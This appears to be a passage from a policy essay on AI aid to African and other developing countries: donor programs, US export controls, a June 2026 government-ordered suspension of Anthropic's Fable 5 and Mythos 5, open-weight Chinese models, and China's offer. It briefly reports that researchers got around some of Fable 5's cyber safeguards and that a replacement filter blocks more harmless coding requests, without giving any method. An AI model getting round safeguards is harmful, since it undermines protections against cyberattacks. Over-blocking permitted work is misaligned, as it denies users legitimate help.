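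Okolo objects that selling technology under the exports policy does not give a country the researchers, regulators and institutions it needs to use the technology well. Okolo cites, for example, a November 2025 agreement under which the State Department would pay Zipline, a California company that delivers medical supplies by drone, up to $150 million to expand in Africa. The payment depends on African governments signing contracts worth $400 million, which heavily indebted countries may be unable to afford. Okolo prefers a late 2024 investment in which the US development finance agency, Google and a Finnish fund put $90 million into Cassava Technologies, an African company building computing capacity with Nvidia's technology.

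Two months after Okolo wrote, the State Department advertised its $4 million program, which answers the criticism in part, though with very little money. The objection can't be to selling as such, because Nvidia makes a sale in the Cassava example too. But there, an African company owns the equipment and its staff learn to run it. Okolo's other suggestion, that American companies export small open-weight models that local researchers can adapt, would have a similar effect at much lower cost. Many African researchers already use China's DeepSeek because it is cheaper than American models.

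### Usefulness, danger and intent

AI4D is more likely than PGIAI to have given recipients something they would otherwise lack, such as the mosquito recordings from Ghana. PGIAI's third aim, local data, could have led to similar work, but none of the companies pledged a specific sum for new datasets. PGIAI's API credits made an existing product cheaper. That could matter a great deal to a small ministry team with no software budget, but there is no sign that any team received them. Similarly, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the exports program could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

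Neither AI4D nor PGIAI would have helped anyone much to run a frontier model without its safeguards. PGIAI's credits were for models that any customer could pay to use, with the same safeguards, and its first call was for projects with a government link. The exports program could transfer more capability than either, and the most of any American effort, because its packages include hardware. But it is commercial, so it can supply only countries that can pay.

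PGIAI shows no more evidence than AI4D of a plan to withhold frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic offered API access but not their models' weights, which is also how they treat paying customers. The Commerce Department imposed the deliberate limits, but its Diffusion Rule did not restrict API access and so did not conflict with PGIAI.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting rules. An American company can therefore equip a data center in São Paulo without the license that a Brazilian competitor would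 need. Brazilians may still use American AI freely, but the rule makes it harder for them to own the machines that run it.

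## Does sharing applications work as a compromise?

None of the funders of AI4D or PGIAI seems to have defended its program as a compromise over frontier AI, though the argument is easy to make. Most of the benefit poor countries can expect from AI in the next few years comes from narrow tools, and from local people who can build, adapt and judge them. Those tools and skills are of little use to an attacker. Donors can therefore fund them generously without sharing the most capable models, and deliver most of the benefit with very little of the danger. The argument also depends on recipients being able to keep what they get, and on a donor's restraint affecting who ends up with dangerous models.

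### Gains and dangers

Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* argues that joining the AI revolution too early is a greater risk than missing it. It gives the example of a small community hospital in Gabon where nurses still keep the patient register by hand and sometimes misplace a patient's whole history, a problem a frontier model can't fix. The Center for Global Development's *AI at the EU–AU Summit* similarly argues that African governments have cheaper, high-impact opportunities they can act on now, while large-scale infrastructure will take time.

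But a general model may be the cheapest way to make narrow tools. A health ministry programmer with a frontier coding agent might build that hospital a digital register in weeks, without waiting for a donor's project. Someone would still have to enter the records. A model somewhat behind the frontier would probably be good enough, too. The claim about gains looks right for now, but "most" is a guess, since AI4D's funders only began paying for trials of what works in October 2025.

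If AI changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, an application such as a crop-disease classifier would offer only a small share of the possible gains. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) consider this scenario in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* and expect most of the gains to go to a few countries, because few are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. Skills and institutions would matter even more, however, since a country without them couldn't make much use of a frontier model it was given.

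Withholding a technology can also do harm that nobody notices at the time. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The philosophers argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have the opportunity. By that standard, a pregnancy help line that works is worth more than a frontier account that nobody uses, but a donor would be wrong to hold back a better help line without a good reason. The comparison with forceps is limited, though, because frontier AI could be used to attack a power grid.

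The claim that applications add little danger is stronger. Someone who learns to adapt an open model to Swahili could use the same skill to remove a model's safeguards, but many people already know how to do that, so a few dozen more graduates make little difference. Surveillance is a more serious worry, and withholding frontier models does little to prevent it, because a government doesn't need one to recognize faces or accents.

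### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. It put Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and released Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defending against cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

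Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official says the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 beforehand.

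Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and exposed no ability that other public models lacked. It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its later tests support its claim about other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws. Barring foreigners from Fable 5 therefore could not keep that ability from China. The government's best reply is that a narrow bypass may lead to a broader one, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a broad one eventually.

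Foreign users regained access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored first to a set of US organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access had weakened some allies' cyber defenses. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after almost three weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

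*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter by Lutnick. They bound Anthropic rather than its users. The company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but blocks more harmless coding requests.

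For aid, the legal precedent may matter more than the outage. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. Even the Diffusion Rule did not restrict API access. Donors who give out API credits must now consider what the US government might do, as well as what the model's owner might do. Foreigners may also have to wait longer for new models, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request on the day of the first exemptions.

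*Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) describes access that a foreign regulator can revoke as "a subscription with a kill switch". Vota instead proposes small open models that are trained further on local data and run on the phones health workers already carry, where the US government can't turn them off. Vota argues that African countries should own the parts that public services depend on, such as the data and the place where a model runs, and borrow the rest. Vota considers national superclusters mostly a way to sell Nvidia chips, and doesn't propose that African countries train frontier models.

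Vota imagines a health worker whose screening tool stops working because it relies on a frontier API, but gives no real case, and no public account seems to identify a development project that the order harmed. The known losses fell on other users. *America Switched Off My AI* (2026), a blog post by a paying customer in South Africa, describes opening Fable 5 to run a personal test and finding it gone. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that Indian developers and companies lost access overnight. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the effect on its Canadian staff. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept running, so a clinic using an older Claude model would not have been affected.

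The order is a better argument against giving API credits than against giving applications, because it could not have affected Ghana's mosquito classifier or the Kenyan help line that runs on a copy of Llama. But an application built on a rented frontier model is as vulnerable as the credits, so a donor could reasonably ask grantees to show that their service also works with a second model. If a rented model made fewer errors than the Kenyan service does, Vota's remedy would also give mothers worse answers in exchange for a service that is less likely to be cut off.

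### Models anyone can download

In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). A donor who leaves frontier models out of an aid program isn't withholding much if the recipient can download a model this good.

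However, the coding scores probably overstate how well Kimi compares with closed models. A Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), lists the closed models' results as "with fallback", which seems to mean that a weaker model took over when safeguards blocked a task. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in real users' sessions, Kimi came first among open models but thirteenth overall. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

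A four-month lag hardly matters to a ministry that wants translation or software, but it can matter a great deal for hacking. GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's Zero Energy network, and GPT-5.6 Sol could not. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in late June, and Moonshot was comparing Kimi with GPT-6 Astra by late October, so the two generations are less than four months apart. Withholding the latest models can therefore limit access to seriously dangerous hacking abilities with little disadvantage to most aid recipients, but only until open models catch up.

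Moonshot also tried to make Kimi itself less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training. The published model retained most of the skill, solving 81 percent of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained on everything and 33.3 percent for the previous Kimi. But unlike a filter on a company's server, this kind of precaution still has some effect after people download the model, unless they train the missing skills back in. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October finding that another open model could turn newly published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Aid agencies can't prevent such attacks by leaving models out of their grants, but they could help ministries update their software faster.

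Kimi is free to download but needs costly hardware to run. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the compressed version takes 18 of them. At Harithas's price of $25,000 each, that is $450,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Few African universities could pay this alone, though several might share the cost. They could also pay a cloud company to host a copy, and move to another host if the first one cut them off.

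Open weights make some ordinary aid more valuable. Once a strong model is free, a university still lacks the computing power to run it and people who can adapt it, and AI4D pays for both.

### Does aid create customers?

A recipient who gets only finished products may remain a customer permanently. Wiaterek and Snoeij think that benefit sharing can resemble dependency, and that the rivalry between the United States and China turns it into a form of soft power, like foreign aid. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but usually received no share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. The same could happen with an African speech dataset if a foreign company used it to improve a product and then sold that product to the speakers. The speakers would at least get a product in their own language, and local developers could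 use the same recordings if the license allowed it.

African researchers often put the question in terms of control. Vota cites Varaidzo Matimba, who studied AI in African program evaluation and asks who has the power to design, deploy and interpret a system. *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa* (Barrett, 2026) argues that AI ecosystems which Africans own and control may offer a path to lasting, self-determined progress. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to material benefit from a technology as separate from a say in how it is governed, so a country could receive excellent applications for decades and still have no say in their governance.

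Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, and two co-authors want partnerships that help Africa meet the conditions for using AI widely (Del Monaco, Thigo and Massally, 2026, *How Africa can re-imagine its artificial intelligence future*). Local labs, data and policy expertise are such conditions, and they are the best answer to the criticism that aid creates customers. Jacaranda Health could move its help line from Llama 2 to Llama 3 because its own staff knew how to retrain a model and had the Swahili data they needed. The same staff could presumably move it to a Chinese model. A government with its own experts can also negotiate harder with suppliers, or decide that it doesn't need the product.

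The defense that aid builds local independence is weaker in practice than in principle. AI4D's 19 graduate students can do little to make a whole continent independent, and a lab that closes when Britain cuts its aid was dependent on a donor instead of a supplier. The American programs of 2026 are easier to criticize for creating dependence, because the State Department wants the officials it trains to buy American technology. A fair test is whether the recipient could switch suppliers, which requires owning its data, being able to export that data in a usable form, and having staff who could run the service on another company's model.

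The journalist Karen Hao goes further, in remarks that the AI Now Institute published. Hao thinks poorer countries should refuse to join Silicon Valley's race for large models and choose smaller, community-based ones. Hao also argues that companies use the fear of bad actors to justify their own control of AI. That is a reasonable suspicion about companies, but the Zero Energy results came from a government institute. Hao and a security-minded donor might fund the same Ghanaian lab for opposite reasons. Who makes the choice still matters, because a country that prefers small models can change its mind later, which it can't do if a donor or a foreign government has decided for it.

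### China's offer

China presents itself as the more generous partner. Okolo reports that China's workshops in Shanghai and Beijing have drawn participants from more than 40 countries, and that it has set up a Group of Friends for AI capacity-building, which meets regularly. China has announced AI farming projects in Kenya and Nigeria and planned a joint agricultural research center with Brazil. Indonesia has asked for China's help with fish farming. Okolo also thinks China's scholarships could train many more AI specialists from developing countries.

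The workshops and meetings have happened, but much of the rest was still a plan or an expression of interest when Okolo wrote in January 2026. Okolo gives no budget for the programs and no count of the people they have helped, so there is even less evidence that they work than there is for AI4D. Okolo bases the case for China more on its record of building ports, railroads and power plants quickly, and on funding that recipients can predict. These are advantages over an American partnership that stopped within months, but less so over Britain, Canada, Germany and Sweden, which Okolo credits with commitments lasting several years.

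Okolo warns that Chinese infrastructure could come with rules that concentrate data in government ministries and allow little independent auditing. The risk is plausible, given China's exports of surveillance technology, but Okolo doesn't describe a case where this has happened.

China's official programs, as Okolo describes them, are much like Western aid. They offer training, meetings and farming applications, but not frontier models. The main difference between the two sides is in what their companies do. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish powerful models for anyone to use, whether or not the user's government takes part in China's official programs.

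Price already draws users to those models. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. An equal share of the PGIAI credits, about $15,000 a country, would have bought 300 million output tokens from Fable 5 or 4.3 billion from V4 Pro. In the week of the June order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, were all Chinese. The order came on the Friday, so it can't explain much of that demand.

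The order did help China's companies promote their models. The maker of the GLM models said that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people", and its shares rose by over 30 percent in a day. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that the order undermined the administration's plan to export American AI. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance broke in 2013, and remembers how long foreign customers' distrust lasted. About 46 countries now put public money into AI projects meant to make them less dependent.

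Western caution mostly changes who supplies models that are a few months behind the frontier. It still limits who gets the newest and most dangerous ones, because no open model yet matches them. That limit depends partly on chip controls, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that the United States bans it from having. A ministry that switches from an American API to a Chinese one would still depend on a foreign company and its government. It would be safer with a downloaded copy or more than one supplier. Malaysia, for example, has said it wants to work on AI with both the United States and China.
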